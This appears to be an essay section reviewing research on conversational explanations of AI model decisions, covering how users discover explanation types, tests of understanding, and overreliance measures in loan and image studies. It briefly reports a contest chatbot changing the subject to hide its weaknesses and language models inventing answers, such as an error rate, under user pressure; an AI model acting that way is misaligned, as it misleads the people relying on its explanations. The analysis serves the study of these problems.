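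Some evidence suggests that a system's choices affect what people find. In the dataset experiment, datasets with common properties, which the ranking favoured, were much easier to reach. People took an average of 8 turns on one browsing task and 21 on the other, where the datasets had less common properties. The ranking also promoted properties such as the data licence, which didn't help people judge whether a dataset was relevant.

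Chatbots can also lead people away from a subject. In *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2018) noticed that a chatbot in their transcripts repeatedly asked unrelated questions, which hid its weaknesses. That chatbot came from a contest in which judges question programs, so changing the subject had an obvious advantage. A bank could use the same technique for different reasons.

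However, adaptive steering did not detectably change which explanation methods people used in the loan experiment. None of these studies measured whether suggestions lead people to ask fewer awkward questions. The size of the problem is therefore unknown, but the incentive is clear enough that designers shouldn't wait for a precise estimate.

Every interface steers its users. A panel lists some options first and leaves others out, and an empty text box favours people who already know what to ask. But suggestions are harder to inspect than a panel. Anyone can read all the labels on a panel and notice if none mentions errors. If suggestions depend on the applicant and the conversation, an outsider has to run many test applications and record what the system offers each time.

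Another reply is that users can ignore the suggestions and type whatever they like. This is a good reply for free-text chat if the system can answer the question, but it doesn't apply to guided chat.

Designers can reduce the risk by always reserving one place for a question about errors or how to challenge the decision, even if people rarely click on it. They can also keep a full list of questions one click away and occasionally shuffle the suggestions to measure how much position matters. LookOut let users set the costs and benefits, but someone who uses a bank's explanation once is unlikely to adjust such settings. The bank's defaults will determine what most applicants see, so a regulator or consumer group would need to check them.

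## How users find out what the system can explain

Suggested questions save applicants from writing their own, but they reveal only the options that the system displays. An applicant who has clicked on three suggestions may still not know that the system can also show earlier applications like theirs.

### Recognising an option or guessing one

A menu lets users *recognize* the question they want answered. The applicant reads "What would have to change?" and decides whether they want to know that. With an empty text box, users have to *recall* what they can ask, which is usually harder. Newcomers have to guess, because they have never seen a list of the explanations.

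Designers of speech interfaces ran into this problem decades ago. Nicole Yankelovich's 1996 article *How do users know what to say?* compares a speech-only program to a command line, because users can't see the functions or limits of either. She notes that graphical interfaces came about largely to make functions visible. An empty chat box hides them again, although a chat window, unlike a phone call, has room for a list of options.

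Users may know that a system has more functions but not know how to find them. In *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers* (2023), nine of 15 people who used Amazon's Alexa had trouble discovering its functions. They felt they used only the most basic ones, though they knew it had many other useful ones. Five of the users didn't know that the add-on functions in Alexa's store are called "skills".

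A visible label can still fail to show users why an explanation is useful. A button marked "Feature attribution" is easy to find and click, but a newcomer may not know why they would want to. Users need to learn that an explanation exists, what question it answers and how to ask for it, and an interface can make one of these clear without the others.

| What the applicant sees | That it exists | What it answers | How to ask |
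|---|---|---|---|
| A button marked "Feature attribution" | Yes | No | Yes |
| A button marked "Which facts counted most?" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A help page that mentions "counterfactual explanations" | Yes | No | No |
| An empty box that accepts any wording | No | No | Partly |

Letting users word questions freely doesn't help those who don't know what to ask. *Touching or Chatting* (2026) studied blind and low-vision people learning about chart types with a language-model assistant. One learner found the violin plot difficult but didn't ask the assistant about it "because I don't know what to ask it". She thought she would have had the same trouble with a human teacher. The paper suggests that the assistant should offer possible questions or check the learner's understanding with easy questions of its own. A chat interface for loan decisions could similarly ask whether the applicant wants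 to understand the refusal or apply again, then show the relevant explanations.

### Seven remedies

| Remedy | What it shows | When | Main cost | Tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening statement | What the system can and can't do | Before the first question | Reading it before it seems relevant | A robot waiter |
| Example questions | Requests that work | At the start, or before a task | People may copy them without learning what else is possible | A book and job recommender, booking chatbots |
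| Rules for phrasing | What a request must contain | At the start, or before a task | A slower first attempt | Booking chatbots |
| Clickable follow-ups | A few possible next questions | After each answer | Other options stay out of sight | A business software assistant |
| Help command | The available options | When the user asks | Users have to think of asking | Voice ordering, booking chatbots |
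| Informative reply to an unsupported request | The limit and the nearest alternative | After a failed request | The user has already wasted an attempt | A robot waiter, booking chatbots |
| Fading guidance | Less help as the user gains experience | Over several sessions | The system has to track experience | Only indirect evidence |

None of the systems in the last column was built to explain a model's predictions, so these results are indirect evidence. The direct evidence comes from ConvXAI, where people who knew less about AI found the chat harder to learn than the panel, and requests for the tutorial fell in the second session. That experiment didn't compare ways of helping users find out what the system can explain.

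### Telling people at the start

*What Can You Say to a Robot?* (Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) tested an opening statement on a robot that seated restaurant guests and took their orders. The study recruited 120 people and analysed results from 113, each of whom talked to one of three versions of the robot. The first version described what it could do and warned that it might mishear before it asked anything. The second explained what it had understood and expected, but only after it detected a problem. The third simply apologised and carried on.

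After one conversation, people who had heard the opening statement rated their enjoyment at 3.93 out of 5, compared with 3.34 among those whose robot only apologised. Their willingness to use the robot again was 4.00, compared with 3.48. The paper's F value for willingness, 1.48, is too small to be significant, but its averages and standard deviations imply a value of about 5, which would be significant. Ratings of ease of use and trust did not clearly differ.

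People who heard the statement also said more per turn, averaging 4.6 words instead of 3.9. Reimann and colleagues interpret this as a sign of confidence that the robot could handle ordinary conversation. That is plausible, but they didn't ask people to list what the robot could do. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an opening statement makes a conversation more pleasant than that it teaches people the options.

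A loan chat could open with a short message, since users are unlikely to read one much longer than this: "I can show which facts counted most, what would have to change for a different decision, and how the model treated similar applications. I can't tell you whether a person reviewed the decision."

### Giving people a question to copy

In *Navigating User Experience of ChatGPT-based Conversational Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked 100 people to find five books and five jobs they liked by chatting with a recommender. Half saw a ready-made request for ChatGPT to ask about their interests one question at a time, adjust its recommendations to the answers and help compare the options. They could copy this request into the text box with one click.

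| Average rating out of 5 | With the example | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 4.05 | 3.52 |
| Transparency | 4.29 | 3.94 |
| Ease of use | 4.27 | 3.92 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and they were larger for people with less experience of recommender systems. People who had the example rated the job recommendations as more accurate but the book recommendations as less accurate.

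These ratings concern how well the system explained its recommendations, so this study is closer to AI explanations than the others are. But the example also changed how ChatGPT responded. A chat that asks about someone's interests before recommending a job may seem easier to understand even if the user has learned nothing about writing requests.

The word counts are consistent with this. People with the example entered an average of 113 words per conversation, compared with 46 for the others. The difference of about 68 words is the length of the supplied request, so most people probably pasted it in and then wrote about as much of their own as everyone else. Zhang, Jin and colleagues didn't test whether people could write a similar request themselves once the example was taken away.

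### Examples against rules

Yeh, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *How to Guide Task-oriented Chatbot Users, and When*, compared giving users example requests with giving them rules for writing requests. Their 126 participants used chatbots to book films and arrange travel, with 14 people in each of nine groups. One group had no guidance. Each of the other eight saw either examples or rules at one of four points: when the chatbot first opened, at the start of each task, on request, or after the chatbot failed to understand something. Everyone did six tasks, took a break and did six similar ones with the same guidance. The times below are averages per successfully completed task.

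| Guidance | People who reported seeing it | First six tasks | Last six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85 s | 68 s |
| Examples when the chatbot opened | 100% | 76 s | 71 s |
| Rules when the chatbot opened | 86% | 80 s | 57 s |
| Examples at the start of each task | 100% | 70 s | 59 s |
| Rules at the start of each task | 93% | 85 s | 60 s |
| Examples on request | 71% | 88 s | 66 s |
| Rules on request | 71% | 91 s | 70 s |
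| Examples after a failure | 57% | 78 s | 69 s |
| Rules after a failure | 36% | 68 s | 52 s |

Examples at the start of each task helped people begin quickly. Of the 56 people given examples, 16 tended to paste in a whole example and change the details. One compared this to editing a template and said it took no thought. People given rules were slower at first because they had to work out how to apply them, but most of the groups with rules improved more in the second half.

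Yeh and colleagues conclude that examples help people start and rules help them learn, but their figures support the first claim better than the second. People with no guidance also got 17 seconds faster, so practice accounts for much of the improvement. When guidance appeared at the start of each task, people given examples were still about as fast by the end as people given rules. People given rules were much faster by the end only when the guidance appeared at the opening of the conversation or after a failure. When it appeared at the opening, many people had skipped the examples as clutter or had to keep scrolling back up to find them.

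Most of the group assigned rules after a failure never saw them. In 146 of its 154 successful tasks, nothing went wrong to trigger the rules. This option looks best in the table, possibly because the group was good at using chatbots or saved time by having nothing to read. When participants later ranked all nine options, 15 per cent put rules after a failure in their top three, compared with 71 per cent for examples at the start of each task.

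The rules covered things like date formats and abbreviations, which modern language models can usually handle without such rules. But users still have to supply the right details. A rule for a loan chat might be "Name the fact you want to change and its new value", and an example might be "What if I borrowed 100,000?" It seems sensible to show both, so that users can copy the example and see from the rule which parts they can change.

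### Help during the conversation

Clickable follow-up questions can keep revealing options after the opening message has scrolled away, as long as each is worth the space. *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions* (Shen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of writing these questions for an assistant in Adobe's marketing software. The newer method considered the user's earlier questions and aimed to suggest related topics and next steps. Ten annotators compared the results. For helping users discover features, they preferred the newer method in 33 per cent of comparisons and the older one in 23 per cent, and rated the two equally good in 40 per cent.

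This advantage is small, and it is based on people's opinions of the suggestions, not on a count of the features that users went on to discover. The team's analysis of real conversations is more useful for designers: 36 per cent of users' next questions were unrelated to what they had asked before. Suggested follow-ups based on the last answer will miss those questions, so users also need a way to see everything else the system can explain.

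A help command can list what the system can explain. In *What Can I Say?* (Kirschthaler, Porcheron and Fischer, 2020), participants ordered takeaway food by voice from a system operated by a hidden person. Each participant placed one order with the options read out at every stage, one with the options read out only on request, and one with no help. They made fewer errors and completed more stages with either kind of help than with none.

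According to Horizon CDT's summary of the experiment, *Supporting discoverability in voice interfaces* (2020), automatic help also saved time compared with no help, despite its longer prompts, and took fewer turns than help on request. Most participants still said they would prefer to ask for help if they used the system often. The trade-off is milder on a screen, because users can skip a written list more easily than a spoken one.

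When help is available only on request, some users never see it. *How should my chatbot interact?* (2019), a survey of chatbot research, describes a study in which 22 per cent of participants asked a chatbot what it could do, often after an error. In the booking experiment, which had a Help button, 71 per cent of the people who could request guidance saw it. The two studies used different chatbots and tasks, so the button may not explain the whole difference, but it is easy to add.

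### When a request is unsupported

In most experiments, researchers give people requests that the system can handle, which hides how often they would otherwise ask for something it can't do. *Revealing User Familiarity Bias in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2023) tested this with two groups. One had detailed instructions based on the system's training data, and the other had only part of those instructions, along with realistic requests that the system didn't support. In the second group, 92 per cent of the dialogues had significant problems, which often kept people from getting what they wanted. Experiments with explanation chats may similarly overstate how well the systems work if the researchers supply the questions.

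When a user asks for an explanation the system can't give, a good reply says so and offers the closest one available, so the user learns both what the system can't explain and what it can. If an applicant asks whether a manager looked at the file, the system could reply, "I have no record of who reviewed your application. I can show which facts counted most in the model's decision."

However, the evidence for such replies is disappointing. The robot that explained itself after problems did not get significantly better ratings than the one that only apologised. This may not have been a fair test, because the explaining robot by chance misunderstood people more often (seven times against three, in samples of ten conversations each) and couldn't explain anything when it failed to hear a person. In the booking experiment, about half the participants put each kind of help after a failure among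 their three least favourite options. One felt mocked when the chatbot revealed that a single sentence would have been enough. Informative replies are a poor substitute for telling people earlier, but they are still necessary because no opening statement can anticipate every request.

### Reducing help over time

People who know the options don't want to keep reading about them. Participants in the voice experiment tended to do worst on the first order they placed, and Horizon CDT's summary recommends adapting help to the user's experience. There is a similar hint in the robot experiment, where people who were extremely familiar with robots rated the opening statement lower, but there were only three of them. Neither experiment tested reducing help as people learned.

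For a loan officer, the system could stop showing the example for an explanation once the officer has asked for it unaided a few times. Counting visits would be simpler but less accurate, since someone can visit twenty times and only look at the attribution. The full list of explanations should stay one click away. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) points out that an AI system's abilities change, so telling users about them once isn't enough. If the bank adds an explanation, even experienced officers need to be told. Refused applicants should get the beginner's version.

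### When nearly every question gets an answer

Users could discover some of an older chatbot's limits when it failed to answer. A language model can write a fluent answer to almost any question, including one the system has no method for explaining. Suppose a loan applicant asks how often the lending model is wrong about people like them, and the system has no error statistics. The chatbot might reply with a sensible paragraph about why lending models can be less accurate for people with short credit histories. The applicant could easily conclude that the system had checked the error rate for similar applicants.

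*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) observes that people tend to overestimate automated assistants, and suggests that it may matter more to tell users which commonly assumed features are missing. It also suggests that users may correct their own mistakes about a limit when they see a request fail. If so, the most persistent misconceptions will be about requests that seem to succeed.

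Instructing the language model to state its limits only partly solves the problem. The paper describes users who insisted that an assistant could do something after it had told them it couldn't. They may have had good reason, since they knew that such assistants make things up, and this denial could have been made up too. Some language models also change a correct answer under pressure much more readily than others. A persistent applicant might therefore get an invented error rate on the second or third attempt.

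The limits should therefore also appear somewhere the conversation can't change. *User Misconceptions* suggests icons or a standard "specs sheet" for common features such as web search. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* favours short notices within the interface over separate documentation, and mentions that the document describing GPT-4's capabilities and limits is more than 60 pages long. A loan chat could show a fixed list beside the conversation of the explanations it can compute and a few it can't that people might expect. The program could also mark each answer that comes from an explanation method, to distinguish it from the language model's general remarks.

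These proposals come from work on programming assistants and AI agents. They are reasonable for explanation chats, but researchers still need to test whether people notice the list or understand the mark.

### Measuring discovery

Satisfaction ratings can't show whether people have found the available explanations. Three simple measures would be more informative:

- *Coverage* is the number of explanation types a user has tried, divided by the number available.
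- *Time to first use* is how long it takes the user to reach each type, starting from when the interface opens.
- *Unaided recall* is the share of available types that the user can name or describe after the interface has closed.

When users are asked to recall what a system can explain, a description in everyday words should count as correct. For example, someone who has never heard of counterfactuals can correctly describe a counterfactual explanation by saying, "It told me what I'd need to change."

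Suppose a loan system can give five types of explanation. One applicant uses a chat with suggestion buttons, and another types questions after reading a short list of examples. The results below are invented.

| Explanation | Buttons: first used | Buttons: recalled | Typing: first used | Typing: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts counted most | 0:20 | Yes | 0:50 | Yes |
| What would have to change | 0:55 | No | 2:40 | Yes |
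| What if the loan were smaller | 1:30 | No | 4:10 | Yes |
| Similar applications | 2:05 | No | Never | No |
| How income affects scores in general | 2:50 | No | Never | No |

The applicant with buttons has a coverage of 100 per cent (5/5) but a recall of only 20 per cent (1/5). The applicant who typed has 60 per cent for both. Clicking a button requires only recognition, so someone can use every explanation without remembering that any of them exists. The people who pasted example requests into the booking chatbots may have been in a similar position, but Yeh and colleagues didn't test their recall.

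The median time to first use of an explanation is 1:30 with buttons. With typing, it is 4:10 if explanations that people never find count as taking longer than any recorded time, but 2:40 if the researcher leaves out the two that were never found. Leaving them out would make an interface look faster when people find fewer of its explanations.

Poor recall does little harm if the buttons are still there when the applicant returns. It matters more if the applicant later phones the bank, or needs an explanation that the system has stopped suggesting. High coverage can be a bad sign, because someone who opens all five explanations may be lost. An applicant who quickly finds the one they need and leaves has a coverage of only 20 per cent. Researchers should therefore also give people a goal that doesn't use the words on the buttons, such as finding out whether a smaller loan would help, and record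 whether they choose the right explanation.

With a language-model chat, the recall test should also count explanations that people name but the system doesn't have. If an applicant lists the three explanations they used, out of five available, and adds "how often it's wrong about people like me", their recall is 60 per cent, but they also have one false belief about what the system can explain. They may rely on that belief when deciding whether to challenge the refusal.

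## What users learn about the model from each interface

An applicant who can list every explanation a loan system offers may still misunderstand how its model decides. Researchers measure people's understanding of a model either by asking them how well they understand it (*felt understanding*) or by giving them questions with right answers (*tested understanding*). According to Mindlin and colleagues, research on conversational explanations has mostly relied on self-reports.

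How well people think they understand a model can differ greatly from how well they judge its accuracy. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, gave 120 people one of two kinds of feature attribution for image classifiers, either Grad-CAM, which lays a heatmap over the picture, or LIME, which marks the patches that counted most. Participants used these explanations to choose the most accurate of three classifiers. Before getting any help, the Grad-CAM group chose correctly just over 80 per cent of the time and the LIME group just under 40 per cent, yet both groups rated their understanding at a little over 4 out of 7.

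The ratings may have been accurate but measured a different kind of understanding than the test did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people could pick the right heatmap by intuition and still be confused about how the method produced it.

### Four kinds of test

| Test | A loan example | How to score well without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | Would the model approve this application? | Guess what any bank would do |
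| Name the important features | Which two facts counted most in this refusal? | Read the names off a chart |
| Answer questions about its behaviour | Does a higher income always raise the score? | Ask the system, if it is still open |
| Find its errors | For which loan sizes is the model most often wrong? | Know a lot about lending |

A user's score for predicting a model's decisions means little without a baseline. If the model refuses 70 per cent of the applications in a test, someone who answers "refuse" every time gets 70 per cent right. Users may also predict decisions correctly from common sense, which is harder to allow for than guessing. Some researchers therefore test people before showing them any explanations, or use a model that makes decisions most people wouldn't expect.

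A test measures what people have learned from an interface only if they can't use it during the test. Otherwise, it measures how well they find and read an explanation. In practice, an applicant deciding whether to reapply for a smaller loan can keep the explanations on the screen. A loan officer who needs to spot one odd refusal among fifty is unlikely to open an explanation for each, and has to rely more on memory.

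### TalkToModel against a dashboard

The strongest result in favour of conversation comes from Slack and colleagues, who compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, a popular open-source dashboard, on a model that predicts diabetes. 13 machine-learning professionals and 45 health workers, 43 of whom had at most read about machine learning online, took a test with the interface open.

Participants completed a tutorial on each interface, then used it to answer five multiple-choice questions. A typical question was whether glucose affected the prediction for one patient more than age did. Participants could also answer "could not determine". Slack and colleagues randomised the order of the interfaces and the questions.

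| Group and interface | Questions answered | Answers that were correct | Correct out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers, dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% | 49% |
| Health workers, TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% | 79% |
| Professionals, dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% | 46% |
| Professionals, TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% | 94% |

The median time per question was 76 seconds with the chat and 159 seconds with the dashboard. Among health workers, 82 per cent found the chat easier and 73 per cent said they would be more likely to use it in future. Only 54 per cent of the professionals said the same about future use, although all their answers with the chat were correct. One of them would "almost always rather look at the data myself".

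Part of the gap arose because the dashboard made it awkward to find the most important features for a single patient. People had to open the right tab, switch to explanations of individual predictions, select the patient and rank the features. Health workers gave 27 of their 57 wrong dashboard answers on two questions of this kind. If all 27 had been right, accuracy on answered questions would have risen from 66 to 82 per cent, still below the chat's 92 per cent.

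The questions also suited a chat because people could type them in almost word for word, much as managers in the factory experiment pasted in their tasks. The study is good evidence that a chat can help newcomers get facts about a model quickly. It doesn't show how much they learned, because they didn't have to answer any questions after closing the chat.

The chat's high score may also have depended on the particular questions or participants, since lay users did much worse with the original TalkToModel in the SimXAI experiment.

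### Choosing questions or reading a report

Mindlin and colleagues took the explanations away before the final test. They first tried diabetes data on 80 computer science students, who struggled to remember numerical thresholds, and some of whom looked up medical terms online. For the main experiment, the team switched to a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The experiment had three phases:

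1. Participants guessed the incomes of ten people, with no explanations.
2. They saw ten altered versions of those people. For each one, they made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and explanations, and then predicted the result for a further altered version.
3. They predicted what the model would say about the original ten, again with no explanations.

One group read a report containing every explanation. The other chose questions from a list and got the answers one at a time in a chat window. Both groups had access to the same kinds of content, including the most important features, a counterfactual and the effect of changing a single feature.

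The analysis covered 107 people. The groups did about equally well in the first phase, but the chat group, whose members chose questions, did better in the last phase (p = 0.004). A randomly chosen member of the chat group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the other group about 65 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The reported p-values match a one-sided test, but the difference is still clear in a two-sided test (p of about 0.007).

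The groups did not differ significantly in felt understanding, confidence, or the predictions people made right after each explanation. The chat group's advantage appeared only in the final test. Mindlin and colleagues think choosing questions probably made people process the answers more deeply. In an earlier version of the paper, they also note that people who read the report often kept their original predictions.

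The team excluded 93 of its 200 participants, and one of its reasons is questionable. Besides people who rushed or failed attention checks, it removed anyone who justified a final prediction by "work-life balance", a random feature that always ranked last in the explanations. Some of them may have been careless, but others may have read the explanations and misunderstood them, which is what the experiment was meant to measure. The remaining groups had 54 and 53 members, so the exclusions probably affected both about equally.

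Within the chat group, people who asked more about individual features understood the model better (r = 0.51), but this may be because keen participants both ask more and learn more. The earlier version of the paper, which analysed the data slightly differently, reported no such correlation. The best performers typically began with the most important features and then looked at what would happen if one feature changed. The worst performers more often skipped the first step. Both the best and worst performers rated the one-feature explanations as the least useful, so users' ratings may be a poor guide to which explanations to offer.

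People in the chat group clicked on questions and never typed any. The result therefore supports letting people choose explanations one at a time over showing them all at once, which a panel of collapsible sections would also do. The final test cases also described people very similar to those in the explanations, so it is unclear how well the learning would carry over to unfamiliar cases.

### Clicking or typing about hotels

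*Explaining Recommendations through Conversations* (Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler, 2023) reports a study of a system that recommends hotels and explains its choices using opinions from guests' reviews. Some of the 162 participants explored the explanations through links and buttons, while others typed questions into a chat. The degree of interactivity also varied within each interface, so some participants had many ways to get more detail and others had few.

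*Argumentative Explanations for Recommendations Based on Reviews* (Hernandez Bocanegra, 2022) reports no significant difference between the two types of interface in how people rated the explanations or the system. The team had expected the chat to do better because people could ask a wider range of questions. In both interfaces, people with more options gave higher ratings. *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler, 2021) had already reported this benefit in a version with only links and buttons.

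More options also gave people more information, such as excerpts from reviews, so the benefit may have come from the content as much as from the interaction. The experiments measured what people thought of the explanations but didn't test what they had learned. In related studies by the same team, people who typed questions asked far more about hotels than about the system or its algorithm, so they could learn a lot about the hotels but almost nothing about how the system ranks them.

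### Answers to follow-up questions

In the image experiments by Zhang and colleagues, people asked questions about an explanation they could already see. The test used five images, and for each one the three classifiers gave the same label but different explanations. For example, a classifier that relied on a Siamese cat's head and body was a better choice than one that also relied on the background.

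The 120 people in the 2023 experiment took this test twice. Between attempts, half chatted with a human expert they believed was a program, and the other half spent 15 minutes reading the same explanation on their own. With LIME, accuracy rose from 38 to 53 per cent after a conversation and from 37 to 40 per cent after reading. With heatmaps, it rose from 82 to 92 per cent after a conversation and fell from 81 to 79 per cent after reading.

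In their 2025 experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the expert with a language model. One group of 20 people talked to EMCEE, which the team had built from the general model LLaVA-1.5. A second group talked to LLaVA-1.5 itself, and a third read for 15 minutes. The figures below are averages across the four attribution methods the team used.

| Group | Correct before | Correct after | Felt understanding before (out of 7) | Felt understanding after |
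|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMCEE | 46% | 67% | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46% | 54% | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Reading | 45% | 47% | 4.15 | 4.1 |

LLaVA-1.5 raised users' sense of understanding by 0.8 points, more than half of EMCEE's 1.3. But of the 100 answers each group gave per test, the number correct rose by only 8 with LLaVA-1.5, compared with 21 with EMCEE. The groups were small, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a weaker chat may increase people's sense of understanding more than their actual understanding.

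Three annotators checked 30 of EMCEE's answers and judged about 83 per cent to be factually correct, compared with 72 per cent for LLaVA-1.5. People evidently learned something despite the errors, but the team didn't check whether they also picked up false beliefs.

Participants asked the two chats 358 questions. About seven in ten were requests to clarify either the explanation on the screen (168 questions), such as how SHAP decides which parts of an image matter, or basic concepts (87), such as what a deep learning model is. The other 103 covered further topics, such as whether the method would work on a picture with several kinds of animal.

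People who only read the explanation probably had many of the same questions but no way to get answers. These experiments are good evidence that answering people's questions helps them understand an explanation. But neither experiment tested a page of written answers to common questions, which might have worked just as well.

### A deliberately flawed model

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared conversational explanations with written answers. With help from a model, 42 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, from facts such as the temperature, wind speed and time of day. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, which raised its average error from about 80 bicycles to about 130 and produced implausible patterns, such as higher predicted demand in strong wind.

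All participants saw the same plots of how each feature contributed to the prediction. Some could also put questions to an assistant that ran on an OpenAI language model and had access to the prediction model. The others had a panel of fixed questions and answers about how to read the plots. The team based this panel on common questions from a pretest and on the topics the assistant was designed to cover, which made it a strong alternative.

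After a tutorial on the plots, participants worked through 16 cases, half of them chosen because the model did badly on them. In each case they saw the model's prediction, made their own and got feedback on both. They could use the assistant or the panel throughout. They then made predictions for a new set of similar cases without the assistant, panel or feedback, with a bonus of up to £8 for accuracy. Finally, they answered eight questions about how the model worked and eight about where it went wrong.

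| Measure | Assistant | Fixed answers | Baseline | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model understanding, share correct | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 by guessing | 0.63 |
| Error identification, share correct | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.17 by guessing | 0.55 |
| Average prediction error, in bicycles | 100.73 | 97.87 | 120.56 for the model | 0.64 |

None of the differences between the groups is significant. The gap of 0.03 in understanding is a quarter of one question out of eight, and people with the assistant made slightly worse predictions. Participants overall clearly beat the model, with an average error of 99.31. But every participant had some form of help, so it isn't clear that either form contributed. People may have improved on the model by using the plots, the feedback or common sense about cycling in bad weather.

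Kruschel and colleagues describe people's use of the help as modest, but give no counts. They suggest that people may have had too little incentive to explore, that the task may have been too simple to prompt questions, or that the plots may already have explained enough. Low use would make any benefit look smaller in the group average. For example, if only a third of the people with the assistant asked it anything, and it raised their understanding scores by 12 percentage points, the group's average would rise by only 4 points, close to the observed difference of 3.

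### Why 42 people can't establish equality

An experiment can fail to find a difference because there isn't one or because it has too few participants. Calculated from the reported figures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in understanding runs from about 9 points in favour of the fixed answers to about 15 points in favour of the assistant. For prediction error, it runs from about 10 bicycles lower with the assistant to about 15 higher. Participants beat the model by only 21 bicycles, so either extreme would be an important difference.

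An experiment with about 21 people in each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference in understanding of around 18 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. To show that two kinds of help are practically equal, researchers first have to decide how small a difference would be unimportant. If they chose 5 points, they would need roughly 270 people in each group.

Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially, because the observed effect was small, but their estimate is too imprecise to support that. The pilot does make an advantage as large as TalkToModel's 30 points very unlikely for this task. For the full study, the team plans to add a group with no assistance, include a model that is harder to interpret, and analyse logs of how people use the help.

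### Why conversation helped in some experiments

People who had talked to EMCEE, or had chosen questions from Mindlin and colleagues' list, did better than the comparison groups even after the chat had closed, so removing the interface before the test doesn't explain why some results were positive and others weren't. People could still use TalkToModel during its test, which may have increased its advantage because every question also tested how easily they could find the answer.

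The strength of the comparison interface explains more of the difference in results. Conversation did clearly better than a dashboard where some answers were hard to find, a report that showed everything at once, and a page that couldn't answer questions. It had no clear advantage over the hotel system's links and buttons or the fixed answers about bicycle rentals, both of which gave people similar help in small pieces. Much of the benefit may therefore come from getting an answer to one's own question, whether by typing or clicking. This conclusion is tentative because the hotel experiment measured only ratings and the bicycle experiment was small. A well-made chat could still have a modest advantage over a well-made panel.

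People also needed the conversation more in the income experiment, where the chat group had to choose a question to see an explanation. In the bicycle experiment, the plots were always on the screen, so people could do the task without using the assistant.

The type of question probably matters too. A chat is well suited to looking up a fact, such as which feature ranked highest for one patient. To find a model's errors, someone has to notice, for example, that the curve for wind speed makes no sense, even if the assistant describes it accurately. Most participants presumably knew that fewer people cycle in strong wind, so they needed a reason to check that curve. An assistant that pointed out the odd curve unasked might have helped more than one that waited for questions.

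## Trust and overreliance

Tests of understanding measure what people know about a model, but not what they do with its advice. Researchers distinguish *trust*, which is an attitude, from *reliance*, which is behaviour. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still follows the advice because nothing better is available. *Overreliance* means following AI advice when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust or confidence don't necessarily reveal either problem.

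### Counting only the disagreements

The obvious measure of overreliance is how often people's final answers match wrong advice. But this treats someone whom the AI talked out of a right answer the same as someone who would have been wrong anyway. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* proposes asking people for an answer, showing them the advice and letting them answer again. Its two measures count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ:

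- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) covers cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person held firm.

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose a loan officer judges ten applications with an AI that is right about seven. They disagree about five. With only two possible answers, one side must be right each time, and here the AI is right in three cases and the officer in two. They agree on the other five, and four of those shared answers must be right to give the AI its total of seven. The officer therefore starts with 4 + 2 = 6 correct answers. If the officer never abandons a shared answer, the final number correct is

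4 + 3 × RAIR + 2 × RSR

| What the officer does after a disagreement | RAIR | RSR | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Always switches | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Switches only when the AI is right | 1 | 1 | 9 |

An officer who always switches to the AI's answer improves from 6 correct decisions to 7, but also accepts both of the AI's mistakes that they had initially avoided. An evaluation based only on accuracy would count this overreliance as a success.

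Always switching to the AI's answer can be reasonable. If the AI's errors have no pattern that a person could spot, the best policy is to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the AI. A low RSR is a problem mainly when people could have recognised the errors, and helping them do so is one of the main reasons for offering explanations.

### 306 people and ten loans

The accuracy rates in the loan experiment by He and colleagues were close to those in this example. The AI judged seven of ten applications correctly, and 20 people in a pilot without AI were right about 60 per cent of the time. In the main study, participants judged whether each applicant was creditworthy and named the three facts that had influenced them most. They then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer.

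A control group saw the prediction with no explanation. The dashboard and guided chat groups could also look at explanations, using the tabs and buttons described earlier. A fourth group had a guided chat that steered them towards the three facts they had named, and a fifth had the GPT-4 chat.

| Condition | People | Minutes | Accuracy | RAIR | RSR | Right advice matched, of 7 | Wrong advice matched, of 3 |
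|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 61 | 22 | 62% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Dashboard | 61 | 34 | 65% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Guided chat | 62 | 52 | 67% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Steered chat | 61 | 45 | 64% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Language-model chat | 61 | 62 | 63% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 6.1 | 2.8 |

The last two columns are approximate. They follow from each group's accuracy and how often its final answers agreed with the AI.

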